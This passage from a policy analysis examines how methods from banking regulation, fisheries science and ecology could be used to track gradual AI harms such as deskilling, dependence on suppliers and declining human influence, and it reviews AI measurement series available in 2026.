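The gap measures build-up over time but captures little about connections between financial firms. The Basel Committee deliberately excluded lending between these firms, although it recognised that rapid growth in such lending can help losses spread. Two of the best-known measures economists have developed for this are CoVaR and SRISK.

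Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier devised CoVaR to estimate how much riskier the whole financial system is when a particular bank is in trouble. It builds on value at risk (VaR), the loss that a firm should exceed only rarely, say 1% of the time. An analyst estimates the system's VaR first when the bank is in its normal state and again when the bank's own losses have reached its VaR. If the system's VaR is $100 billion in normal times and $160 billion when the bank is in distress, the bank's ΔCoVaR is the difference, $60 billion. A positive ΔCoVaR means that the bank and the system tend to have large losses together, but not necessarily that the bank causes the system's losses, since a fall in house prices could hit both.

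SRISK, which Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle developed, is the capital that a bank would be missing in a crisis:

SRISK = k·D − (1 − k)·(1 − L)·W

Here D is the bank's debt, W is the market value of its shares, k is the share of its assets that capital should cover, and L is the fraction of W that the bank would lose in a severe stock market fall. If k is 8%, a bank with debts of $900 billion and shares worth $100 billion needs $80 billion of capital today, so it appears to have enough. But if its shares would halve in a crisis, its SRISK is 72 − 0.92 × 50, or $26 billion. Analysts can add up the shortfalls of all the banks to see how much capital the system would lack if they were all in trouble at once.

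Both measures rely heavily on share prices, so the volatility paradox affects them too. In a boom, the market value of a bank's equity is high, so its SRISK looks small. Adrian and Brunnermeier tried to address this with a forward-looking version of CoVaR, which predicts a bank's future contribution to systemic risk from slower-moving characteristics such as its size and how much it borrows.

### Stress tests

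In a stress test, a regulator describes a bad but plausible scenario, such as a deep recession in which house prices collapse, and estimates how much each bank would lose and how much capital it would have left. American regulators ran a stress test in 2009 to decide how much capital the largest banks had to raise.

A stress test has two of the three parts of Kaplan and Garrick's triplet, a scenario and a consequence, but doesn't need the third, a probability. Repeating the test can also reveal a slow change. If a regulator tested banks against the same hypothetical recession every year and the projected losses kept growing, the banks would be getting weaker, even if no recession ever came. A hospital that switches its software off for a day every year and counts the missed polyps is running a similar test.

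The results of a stress test depend on its scenario. Drehmann and colleagues noticed that economic output often didn't slow down before banking crises, so stress tests that begin with a weak economy, as many do, fail to capture the way a lot of crises develop. A regulator who tests each bank separately can also miss risks to the whole system, as supervisors did before 2008, unless the test includes the effects of all the banks trying to sell the same bonds.

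### Monitoring AI in finance

Financial regulators have started to apply this experience to AI. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) lists indicators that national authorities could collect. The Board coordinates those authorities but can't compel them. Two of the report's concerns are relevant to gradual harm. Many firms could come to depend on a few AI suppliers, and firms with similar AI models could start to buy and sell at the same time.

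For suppliers, the proposed indicators include:

- the share of firms' AI applications that come from outside companies;
- the number of critical AI services that depend on one supplier or a closely connected group;
- the number of systemically important firms whose critical operations rely on outside AI;
- the cost and performance of rival AI services, as a sign of how easily a firm could switch.

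The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed UK financial firms about their use of AI. Outside companies supplied 33% of AI uses in 2024, up from 17% in 2022. The three most popular model suppliers made up 44% of all those firms named, up from 18%. By their own assessment, firms considered only about 16% of the externally supplied uses highly material to their business. Incident reports would not have shown these increases, because a firm has no incident to report when it signs up with the same supplier as its competitors.

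The Financial Stability Board could offer only indirect indicators of similar behaviour among market participants, such as how many firms use each popular model. It found little evidence so far that AI makes markets move together, but it pointed to a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), which found that trading volumes and price movements were associated with ChatGPT outages. Caosun and Aral suggest using natural experiments of this kind.

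Regulators are at an early stage of monitoring AI. The Financial Stability Board surveyed authorities in 19 jurisdictions and received 28 responses. Fewer than half of the respondents collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often, whereas regulators are supposed to review the capital buffer every quarter. Respondents also disagreed on what counts as AI. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks about whether they use AI, but not about whether they could manage without it.

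The indicator for switching has the same limitation, because a bank that could move to another supplier within a day might still have no staff who could assess a loan without AI. The indicators also lack thresholds like the 2 and 10 points of the credit gap, so a regulator who sees the 44% rise to 60% has no agreed point at which to act.

### What carries over to other AI harms

The sliding scale is probably the easiest part to copy. Unlike the response to a single threshold, the capital buffer grows with the danger. The endoscopy unit already has one session a week with the software off. It could add none while the index is at 88 or above, two when the index is at 80 or below, and a proportional amount in between:

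extra sessions = 2 × (88 − index) / 8

At 84, this gives one extra session. In the model of the unit's skill, the index would then settle at about 82, safely above the floor, instead of falling to 64. The doctors would start practising more while their patients were still getting good care.

A health body could also use the approach behind SRISK. It could estimate how many urgent examinations doctors at all 400 hospitals could do safely if the supplier failed everywhere for a week, and compare this with how many patients would need one. This would assess the hospitals together, instead of asking each one how it would cope with its own outage.

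Copying the gap's moving trend would be a mistake. The filter subtracts slow growth in debt because much of that growth is harmless and reflects a maturing financial system, but in a gradual harm, the slow change is what needs to be detected. If the skill index had fallen by 0.75 points every quarter since measurement began, the filter would treat the whole straight-line decline as trend, and the gap would be zero.

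Finance also has four advantages that are hard to reproduce, one of which is its long records. The British credit series starts in 1963, while a hospital that begins testing its doctors today will need years of results before it can tell a decline from a few bad months.

Banking crises also recur, so researchers could choose the 2- and 10-point thresholds by comparing dozens of them. Software outages happen repeatedly too, and hospitals could in time learn what level of skill keeps patients safe during one. Gradual disempowerment, if it is as permanent as Kulveit and colleagues fear, could happen only once, so nobody could set a threshold from earlier cases.

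Because loans are all measured in money, a regulator can also add a mortgage to a factory loan and divide the total by GDP. No one has a similar way to add a doctor's missed polyps to a lawyer's badly drafted contracts, so a measure of skill will probably have to cover only one profession.

Finally, bank regulators can order a bank to raise capital when the bank sees no need for it. They can act on a warning that is right only about half the time because governments gave them this power after a crisis in which the worst-hit rich countries lost more than 10% of a year's output. Deskilling has caused no such crisis, and a health regulator who ordered 400 hospitals to switch off working software for part of each week would have much weaker evidence.

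## How ecologists monitor slow decline and tipping points

In July 1992, Canada closed the northern cod fishery off Newfoundland, where people had fished for about 500 years. The cod had fallen to about 1% of their historic numbers. The decline had taken decades, but boats that fished the densest shoals could still fill their nets almost to the end. Unlike bank regulators, who can read a country's debts from its accounts, fisheries scientists have to estimate a stock they can't see, much as a hospital has to estimate its doctors' unaided skill.

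### Good catches from a shrinking stock

A stock assessment is an estimate of how many fish there are and how many people can catch without running the stock down. Scientists combine several kinds of data, including the weight and age of the fish that boats land and the results of surveys by research vessels. They may also use the catch rate, such as the tonnes of fish that a boat catches per hour of trawling. The simplest assumption is that the catch rate is proportional to the number of fish:

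catch per hour = q × N

Here N is the number of fish and q is the catchability, the share of the stock that one hour of trawling removes. If q is constant, a stock that has halved will give half the catch. But cod gather in dense groups, and skippers look for those groups. If fish from the thinly populated water nearby keep joining them, the boats can go on making good catches while the surroundings empty. Catchability then rises as the stock falls. Fisheries scientists call this hyperstability, and often describe it with an exponent β between 0 and 1:

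catch per hour = c × N^β

The constant c only sets the scale. If β is 0.3, an illustrative value, losing 90% of the fish cuts the catch rate by only half.

Research vessels avoid much of this problem because they also tow their nets where few fish live. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* analysed such surveys for the years before the closure.

| Cod caught in one survey tow | Share of tows, 1981 | Share of tows, 1992 |
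|---|---|---|
| Under 100 kg | 76% | 97% |
| 100 to 500 kg | 22% | 2% |
| Over 500 kg | About 1.5% | About 1.5% |

By 1992, nine tenths of the medium catches had disappeared (middle row), but the densest groups of fish were still as common as in 1981. A skipper who fished only those groups would have had little reason to worry. The densest groups disappeared from the surveys only after 1992. As the stock shrank, each hour of trawling also removed a larger share of the remaining fish.

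*Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* identifies overfishing as the only significant cause of the cod collapse, while *Signatures of the collapse and incipient recovery of an overexploited marine ecosystem* also mentions a long period of cold water. Catch rates could have misled people under either explanation. According to *Local overfishing may be avoided by examining parameters of a spatio-temporal model*, this happened further south, on the Scotian Shelf, where catch rates from places with plenty of cod didn't reveal that the stock was shrinking into its core range until it was too late.

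Results with AI can be hyperstable too. In the model of the endoscopy unit, results with the software on hardly change while the doctors' unaided skill falls. This happens because the software makes up for the doctors' lapses, whereas catches hold up because the cod crowd together. But a manager who checks only assisted results is like the skipper who measures only where fish are still plentiful. Testing doctors without the software is closer to a survey tow in water that nobody fishes. The steady share of dense tows is another reason to look at how results vary among doctors.

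When a warning comes too late, recovery can take decades or fail. In 2019, after the northern cod fishery had been closed for 27 years, the spawning stock was 398,000 tonnes. According to *Current freezing and thawing scenarios employed by North Atlantic fisheries*, this was only 48% of the limit reference point, the level below which Canadian officials consider a stock to be seriously harmed. The moratorium lasted until 2024. *Catastrophic dynamics limit Atlantic cod recovery*, which examined 19 collapsed cod stocks, notes that most attempts to help cod recover had failed. Its explanation involves hysteresis, in which removing the pressure that changed a system doesn't return it to its old state, or does so only after a long delay.

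### Shifting baselines

Scientists with good surveys still need to choose a baseline to compare them with. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly noticed that each generation of scientists tended to treat the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal. They measured later losses from that point, and the next generation started again from the depleted stocks. Pauly called this the shifting baseline syndrome.

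Suppose five generations of scientists each see a fish stock shrink by 20% during their careers. Each generation can truthfully report a moderate decline, but 0.8⁵ is about 0.33, so about two thirds of the original fish are gone by the end.

The hospital made the same mistake over months instead of decades, because its quarterly reviews compared each index reading only with the previous one. Staff turnover could make the error worse. A clinical lead who joined the endoscopy unit three years after it adopted the software would find an index of about 81. If the new lead took that as normal, a drop to 78 would look like a loss of 3 points instead of 12. Younger doctors who had always worked with the software on might have no earlier unaided results for comparison.

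Pauly wanted scientists to make more use of old records, including anecdotes they usually dismissed. Hospitals are in a better position than those scientists because many already have detection rates from before they bought AI and can keep them. Comparing later rates with these would show how much had changed, though the hospital would still have to decide how much of the lost skill it wanted back.

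### Slow recovery as a warning

Some ecosystems change little for years and then shift quickly to a different state. A clear lake may absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for a long time, then turn murky and stay that way even if the farmers use less. A tipping point is the point at which a small extra push causes such a shift. Ecologists have looked for ways to tell that a tipping point is near without knowing exactly where it is.

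Their best-known method relies on critical slowing down. Near some tipping points, the forces that normally bring a system back to its usual state get weaker, so it recovers more slowly from small shocks. A simple equation shows how this would look in the data:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

Here x(t) is how far the system is from its usual state on day t, such as how far the amount of algae in a lake is above or below average. The number a is the share of that distance that remains a day later, and the noise is a new random shock each day. If a is 0.5, a shock of 10 units shrinks to 5 the next day and 2.5 the day after. If a is 0.9, it shrinks only to 9 and then 8.1.

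Slow recovery has two effects that ecologists can measure. Each day's value resembles the previous day's more closely, and the correlation between them, called the autocorrelation, is equal to a. The variance of x also rises, because new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded. Let V be the variance of x and σ² the variance of the noise. In the long run V is the same from one day to the next, so:

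V = a²V + σ², which gives V = σ² / (1 − a²)

| a (also the autocorrelation) | Days for a shock to shrink by half | Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50.3 |

As a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance almost quadruples, even though the shocks are no larger. Variance can also rise for an unrelated reason, such as a stormy summer that brings bigger shocks. In this equation the size of the shocks doesn't affect the autocorrelation, so it helps to look at both variance and autocorrelation.

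### An experiment on a whole lake

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) tested the theory in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* by deliberately changing a lake's food web. At first, the lake was dominated by small fish that eat zooplankton (tiny animals), and it had only 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat other fish. The researchers added 12 bass in July 2008 and two groups of 15 in the summer of 2009, slightly more than doubling the original number. They expected the bass to breed and reduce the number of small fish, allowing larger zooplankton to become more common and eat more of the algae.

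The researchers used a nearby lake that bass already dominated as a reference. Both lakes had the same weather, so the researchers could tell whether a change in the first lake was likely to come from the added bass. They sampled both lakes daily during three summers, and floating sensors measured chlorophyll, which indicates the amount of algae, every five minutes.

The food web changed much as the researchers had predicted. By late August 2009 the lake had about 1,300 young bass. The small fish declined, and by mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar levels of small fish, zooplankton and chlorophyll.

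The warning signs appeared in the chlorophyll data about 13 months before the lakes converged. For most of July 2009, the lake recovered very slowly from small disturbances and its autocorrelation was close to one. Variance was also high for much of that summer. The food web was already changing by then, so a manager who wanted to keep the old one would have had to stop a change in progress. Carpenter and colleagues didn't test whether that was possible.

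The researchers also made conditions as favourable as they could by changing the lake slowly compared with how often they sampled it, and by using a reference lake. They warn that the signals may fail when something pushes a system too fast or when measurements contain large errors. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter acknowledged that such intense monitoring might not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

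### False alarms and missing signals

Researchers can't usually experiment on whole ecosystems, so many have tested warning signals on historical records of systems that collapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows how this can mislead them. The title refers to a mistake about probability in a California criminal case. An expert witness testified that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching a description of the culprit, and a court convicted a man who matched. But in a city of millions, several innocent people might match, so the match alone didn't make him likely to be guilty. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968.

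Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations under conditions that never got worse. A population recovered from most losses, but if a run of bad luck took it below a certain size, it died out. They selected 266 populations that collapsed this way and examined the data from just before each collapse. Many showed rising variance and autocorrelation, significantly more so than populations in general, although nothing had been pushing them towards a tipping point.

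This happened because a population collapses by chance only after many losses in quick succession. Those losses take it far from its usual size, which raises the variance, and they all go in the same direction, which raises the autocorrelation. Boettiger and Hastings argue that each population was still likely to recover when the signal appeared, so the signal was not a successful warning even though the population did collapse. A follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), adds that any large random deviation can mislead researchers in this way, even if no collapse follows.

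Critics of selection bias in tests of warning signals exempt experiments such as the whole-lake study, because the researchers chose the lake before they knew what would happen to it. But a single altered lake can't show how often the signals work. Ecologists also need to count false alarms in lakes and fisheries that didn't collapse, as researchers who tested the credit-to-GDP gap had to do for countries and years without a crisis.

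Broader tests on real data have been discouraging. In 2023 the ecologist Duncan O'Brien and colleagues tested a range of warning signals on plankton records from lakes around the world. Most did no better than chance at predicting abrupt changes, and few of those changes seemed to involve the kind of tipping point the theory was designed for.

A decline without a tipping point may give no signal. If the average fish stock falls a little every year but still recovers from small shocks as quickly as before, its variance and autocorrelation around the trend stay the same. Recovery can also slow in a system that has no tipping point, as in the endoscopy unit's skill model. When doctors in the model practise less, they recover more slowly from a bad spell, and the share of a shock that remains after a year rises from 61% to 87%. A statistician with enough data would clearly detect this slowing,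 but skill would gradually settle at 64.

### Planetary boundaries

Scientists can also set a limit for a slow change without waiting for statistical warnings. In 2009 Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed limits, called planetary boundaries, for nine processes that keep conditions on Earth fairly stable. Their reference point is the Holocene, the mostly mild and stable period of about 11,700 years in which people developed farming and cities.

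Each process has one or two control variables, measured quantities that represent its condition. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025) shows 13 control variables. One of the two variables for climate change is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which was about 280 parts per million (ppm) before industrialisation. Its boundary is 350 ppm and its high-risk line is 450 ppm. Below the boundary is the "safe operating space", and between the two lines is a zone of increasing risk. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* describes the boundaries as buffers before a critical threshold, so crossing a boundary doesn't mean that the threshold has been reached.

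The 2026 assessment found seven of the nine processes beyond their boundaries. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reports them by zone.

| Zone in 2026 | Processes |
|---|---|
| High risk | Climate change; biosphere integrity (the condition of living nature); flows of nitrogen and phosphorus; novel entities, such as synthetic chemicals |
| Increasing risk | Land use; fresh water; ocean acidification |
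| Safe | Aerosols (particles in the air); the ozone layer |

All seven breached planetary boundaries are at their highest recorded levels, while ozone and aerosols have improved over the past decade, according to We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026). Sangomla adds that the ozone layer's recovery has slowed and that aerosols exceed safe levels in some regions, including South Asia, even though the global average is acceptable. An average skill index for all 400 hospitals could similarly hide a group of hospitals with dangerously low skill.

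A table like this shows officials the state of a slow process, and updating it every year shows which way the process is moving. The AI entry in the British government's list of chronic risks shows neither. But the limits in the table need a basis, and scientists disagree about whether some of them have one.

The sharpest dispute over planetary boundaries is about biodiversity. Montoya, Donohue and Pimm (2018), in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity*, called the idea of a safe operating space for biodiversity vague and said it encouraged harmful policies. The framework had used the global extinction rate as one of its control variables. They pointed out that this rate jumps briefly whenever the last member of a species dies, and asked why that should make the planet collapse. They wanted policy to rest on research into how biodiversity affects ecosystem stability.

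The framework's developers had replied by late 2017, soon after the critique first appeared online. *A fundamental misrepresentation of the planetary boundaries framework* (2017), published by the Stockholm Resilience Centre, accused the critics of confusing boundaries with tipping points. A boundary is a cautious limit, so it can be useful even if no tipping point lies beyond it. The reply also accepted many of the critics' points about local and regional biodiversity. In *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary*, Montoya, Donohue and Pimm welcomed the distinction but said they struggled to find it in the framework's own publications, which had used both ideas from the start. Pimm, Davies and Gittleman have since objected that the biodiversity boundaries keep changing and will harm practical conservation.

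The distinction is sound, but it weakens the limit's scientific authority. Scientists can explain why a limit should be set below a known tipping point, but where there may be no such point, the limit depends more on how much loss people are willing to accept, which measurements can't settle. A limit can also affect policy badly, because a government below it may feel free to do more damage and one far above it may give up.

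The boundary for novel entities shows how hard it can be to choose a usable number. *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities* explains that scientists left it undefined for more than a decade, then argued that the world had crossed it because companies were releasing new substances faster than anyone could assess them. Later they set it at zero because they considered only a complete absence of such substances safe. The critique objects that society relies on these substances, and that a limit of zero gives no way to track how severe the risk is or how it develops.

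### Applying the methods to skill, dependence and institutions

To track skill, the hospital can copy the cod surveys by giving its unaided tests to every doctor, including those it expects to do badly. Critical slowing down would be much harder to use. Carpenter and colleagues calculated each value of variance from 28 daily readings. A hospital that tested its doctors once a quarter would need seven years to collect that many, and in the skill model the index would already have fallen below 78 after four and a half years. Testing more often wouldn't help much if each test covered only a few patients, because chance would account for most of the variation.

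A reference group would be more useful. If some of the 400 hospitals hadn't yet adopted the software, a health body could compare their doctors with those at the other hospitals, as Carpenter and colleagues compared the two lakes. A change in training or in the patients being examined would probably affect both groups. But hospitals choose whether to adopt AI, so the groups may have differed from the start.

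The hospital could also use the boundary method, since it doesn't require knowing the exact point of danger. The register's figure of 78 looks more precise than any such figure could be. Suppose specialists agree only that unaided care becomes unsafe somewhere between 74 and 82. The hospital could set its boundary at 82, treat 74 to 82 as a zone of increasing risk, and record why it chose to be cautious.

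When the harm is dependence, slow recovery is worth measuring directly. Suppose a hospital needs two days to clear its backlog of patients after a one-day software outage in the first year, and five days after a similar outage in the fourth. The hospital has become less able to cope, and its manager can see this without calculating variance. Researchers could partially test Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that many small harms wear down society's resilience by measuring how long public services took to recover from similar shocks over several decades. But real shocks are rarely that similar, and a decade without shocks would provide no data, so hospitals and governments would have to hold drills.

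Institutions are much harder to monitor than lakes, partly because people, unlike algae, react to what they learn. If a government reported signs that public trust was close to collapse, the news might frighten people and reduce trust further, or it might prompt reforms that prevented the collapse. A warning that worked in this way would look like a false alarm in the records.

People also disagree about which changes are harmful. Carpenter and colleagues changed their lake's food web, and someone who liked bass fishing might have preferred the new one. The theory predicts the same warning signs whether a change is harmful or welcome. Larger swings in election results could come before a democracy breaks down or before a reform that most voters want, so a statistician who detects them still can't tell whether anyone should intervene.

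A boundary for human influence would face both this disagreement and the problem with novel entities. Nearly every government department would immediately exceed a limit of zero reliance on AI, and the limit wouldn't show whether a department's reliance was getting worse. A more useful control variable might be the share of official decisions that a person has reviewed, provided the reviewers had the time and authority to change them. But a citizen who trusts AI to decide benefit claims fairly would accept a much lower share than one who wants a person to answer for every refusal. Ecologists have had decades of data and still argue about how much biodiversity loss is too much, so a dispute over this limit would probably last at least as long.

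## Comparing the methods on AI harms, and who acts on a warning

The table compares five methods on three gradual harms: deskilling in one hospital, dependence across a profession, and declining human influence in a country. No single method works for all three. The last column covers only statistical signals such as rising variance and slow recovery. It leaves out ecologists' surveys and long baselines, which would improve any of the other methods.

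| | Ordinary register | Register with thresholds | Stock-and-flow indicators | Financial-style monitoring | Ecological warning signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deskilling in one hospital | Misses it until it harms a patient | Detects it | Detect it and help to work out how much practice would stop it | Little use for one hospital | Too few readings |
| Dependence across a profession | Misses it | Detects it only if a national body keeps the row | Detect it if hospitals hold drills | Best fit | Might appear as slower recovery after outages |
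| Declining human influence in a country | Misses it | No agreed threshold | Indirect measures only | Indirect measures, with no past cases to set thresholds | Can't tell harm from reform |
| How early | After the harm | Years ahead, with a long horizon | Sometimes before skill has fallen | Two years or more before many banking crises | About a year, in one lake |
| Data needed | Incident reports | Repeated tests | Tests and counts of practice | Comparable figures from every organisation, over many years | Very frequent readings |
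| False alarms | Few, because there are few alarms | Depend on the test's accuracy | Many, if managers watch only the flows | About half of warnings in banking | Unknown, probably many |
| Who must act | The row's owner | The row's owner | Nobody, unless someone links them to a decision | A regulator with legal powers | Nobody, unless someone links them to a decision |

Deskilling in one hospital is the easiest case, because the hospital can test its own doctors and change how they work. The same test can be used for both a threshold and a stock-and-flow indicator. Counting unaided examinations gives an earlier warning, but it can be a false alarm, because experienced doctors may do fewer of them for months without getting worse, as apparently happened in the Norwegian trial.

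At a given threshold, the share of warnings that are false depends on how accurate the test is and how many hospitals have a real problem. Suppose all 400 hospitals act on any result below 84, and the true index is 82 at 40 of them and 88 at the other 360. If the test has a standard error of 2 points, about 34 of the 40 weaker hospitals and 8 of the others get a warning, and 80% of the warnings are correct. If the standard error is 4 points, about 28 of the weaker hospitals and 57 of the others get a warning, and a third of the warnings are correct.

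Financial-style monitoring is the best fit for detecting dependence across a profession, because detection requires figures from many hospitals at once. A health regulator could record how many hospitals use each supplier and see concentration rise as they signed contracts, perhaps years before their doctors lost any skill. But hospitals can share a supplier and still manage without it. To test this, the regulator would also need joint drills, and recovery times after real outages could also help.

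None of the methods tracks human influence well. A government would have only indirect measures of it and couldn't calculate a false alarm rate, because no country has been through the whole process. The people who would have to act on a warning might also include the officials who had handed their decisions over to AI.

### Measurements that exist in late 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reviews the evidence on AI risks with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its chapter on systemic risks covers the labour market and human autonomy, roughly people's ability to set their own goals and act on them. The report is public and has come out about once a year, but it summarises existing research rather than providing a series of measurements.

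Bengio and colleagues found mixed results on jobs. Studies in Denmark and the United States detected no effect on overall employment, while others found falling demand for younger workers in occupations exposed to AI. Their evidence on skill came partly from the Polish colonoscopy study. They gave the drop as about 6%, but it was 6 percentage points, about a fifth of the original rate. They also considered whether many small losses of autonomy could add up until they crossed a threshold and affected society as a whole. They called this "highly speculative" and said that researchers lack methods to detect or measure such effects.

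Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) gave slow harms their own category, "Social Cognition and Structural Risks", in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November report for the World Internet Conference. These risks accumulate through changes in jobs, education and dependence on tools, "rather than appearing in a single incident". They rated the severity as "limited current harm", with effects that build up, and recommended long-term monitoring by occupation and population group. This approach is better than an ordinary register, which may omit a harm with a low current score.

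But Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh set no numerical thresholds, so nobody can tell what result should change the rating. They plan a new report every year, and assessors who look mainly at current harm could call a slow decline "limited" each time, as the hospital did at its quarterly reviews. They also don't include shared measurement of slow harms in their five priorities for international cooperation, which are model evaluations, verification, incident reporting, the governance of agents and open models, and help for countries with less capacity.

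Several organisations publish regular measurements. OpenAI (2026) started a public data series called Signals, and Anthropic (2026) publishes the Anthropic Economic Index. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes a US government survey of businesses. *Navigating the uncharted* introduces a team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that monitors how people use advanced AI.

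| Series | What it measures | How often | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau business survey | Share of US firms that use AI or expect to | Every two weeks | Anyone |
| OpenAI Signals | Topics and purposes of consumer ChatGPT messages | Monthly figures, with updates planned every quarter | Anyone can see totals; the company keeps the messages |
| Anthropic Economic Index | What people use Claude for and how much they delegate | Daily samples, with reports every few months | Anyone can see totals; the company keeps the conversations |
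| AISI monitoring | Use of advanced AI, including overreliance and emotional dependence | Occasional reports | The UK government; some findings are public |
| OECD incident monitor | Media reports of AI incidents and hazards | Monthly counts | Anyone |
| Official labour statistics | Employment and pay, by age and industry | Usually monthly or quarterly | Anyone can see totals |

The American business survey comes closest to what financial regulators have, because it is frequent and nationally representative. Between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. TechInformed reported an official figure of just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. The result depends heavily on whether firms are weighted by employment, because large firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when weighted by employment.

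OpenAI's figures cover far more people, but the company can change how it produces them. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, pointed out a break in the series in October, when OpenAI increased its monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million and restated its figures for earlier months. An earlier paper had put non-work use above 70% in June 2025, while the new series puts it at 67.8% in September 2026. The apparent slight fall between the two may come only from the change of method.

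OpenAI also leaves out enterprise accounts and its coding agent. The share of consumer messages about work fell from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2% in September 2026, but some people may have moved their work to an employer's account. Researchers can download all the published figures for free from *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), but they can't reclassify the messages to check whether a trend is real.

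Anthropic has gone further by asking people about their skills. In a survey linked to the usage of about 9,700 people, 68% said they learned more with AI, and those who delegated most were about as likely to say so as everyone else. But about 30% of respondents worked in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. Anthropic also acknowledges that these are self-assessments and "do not rule out skill erosion". The doctors in the endoscopy unit could honestly have said they were learning more while their index fell.

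The OECD's monitor is the only one of these series that counts events. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh report that it recorded about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Some of the increase may reflect more press coverage. A slow loss of skill would enter the count only if a journalist wrote about it as an incident or a hazard.

### Harms that nobody tracks

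None of these series measures how well people work without AI. Researchers have measured this in single studies, including a mathematics experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe. After losing access to an AI tutor that could give them answers, students who had practised with it scored about 17% lower in exams than students who had never had it. A school system could repeat such a test every year, but no continuing public series of such tests seems to exist for students, doctors or lawyers.

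There also seems to be no data over time on how long a profession would need to restore safe service without AI. AISI has some evidence about emotional dependence. It surveyed 2,028 people about using AI for companionship and support. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes how, when the companion app CharacterAI went down, negative posts rose sharply on a Reddit forum for its users, and some users described symptoms of withdrawal. People who post on such a forum are probably more attached to the app than most users. AISI also names overreliance in critical services, such as energy grids, as a priority and plans to develop risk indicators. It concentrates on harms it thinks it can feasibly track, which is practical but favours those that are easiest to measure.

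The nearest thing to a measure of human influence may be a study of a single company, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It found that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. A government department could track the same two numbers, which would show how much its staff could possibly supervise, but not whether they could still change a decision. A department might also have good reasons not to read everything.

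### Why a warning may lead to nothing

Slow harms usually have several possible causes. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite a Bank of Korea study in which employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries with high exposure to AI accounted for 268,000 of this, or 94%, while employment among people in their fifties grew in the same industries. The pattern suggests AI contributed, but the study couldn't separate its effect from other influences, such as changes in how firms hire. A minister who wanted to wait could fairly say the cause was uncertain.

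Employers can also reduce their need for people without dismissing anyone. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Nobody knows who would have got a job that a firm never advertised, whereas a dismissal has a date and a person who may complain about it.

Even when the cause is clear, there may be no one to act. Each of the 400 hospitals can improve its own doctors' skill, but none can make the profession less dependent on one supplier. AISI advises the government, but a risk assessment doesn't oblige any department to act. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in how the UK regulates AI, including access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop. These powers would help a regulator deal with a dangerous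 model, but they would help less with lost skill, because people would go on losing practice when they used its replacement.

Companies also control most of the data. Bengio and colleagues say that limited access to real conversations prevents independent researchers from evaluating how AI affects its users. Companies have good reasons to protect people's privacy, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish more than they have to. But companies also sell the products whose effects they measure, and they choose which questions to ask. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by testing people instead of studying their chats, since a hospital can switch the software off for an examination without the supplier's permission.

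Finally, acting on a false alarm can be expensive. In most of the workplace experiments that Bengio and colleagues reviewed, AI raised productivity by 15% to 30%. If a regulator made everyone work without it one day in five, output would fall by roughly 3% to 5%. Governments that act early may adopt policies that don't work or do harm, while those that wait may leave people exposed, a problem Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma."

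The dilemma is less severe for measurement than for restrictions. By the same arithmetic, testing people without AI for one day a year would cost less than 0.1% of output. A sensible government would therefore start testing even when the evidence of harm is weak, and require regular unaided work only where the tests found a decline. This wouldn't help with harms that nobody knows how to test for, such as a loss of political influence.

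### Fixed rules and discretion

A manager with full discretion will often wait, because the downsides of acting are immediate and the benefits are uncertain. Delays that are each reasonable can add up to an unreasonable five years. A fixed rule helps because people agree on the response before they know the result, when nobody yet has a reason to dispute the number.

But a fixed rule can go wrong when the measurement changes. Suppose the American government had promised in early 2025 to review job training once 15% of firms used AI. The Census Bureau's survey put adoption at around 9% by the middle of that year. In November, the bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services" and asked instead about "any of its business functions", according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The next results were above 17%. The government would have had to begin its review without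 knowing how much of the rise came from the new wording.

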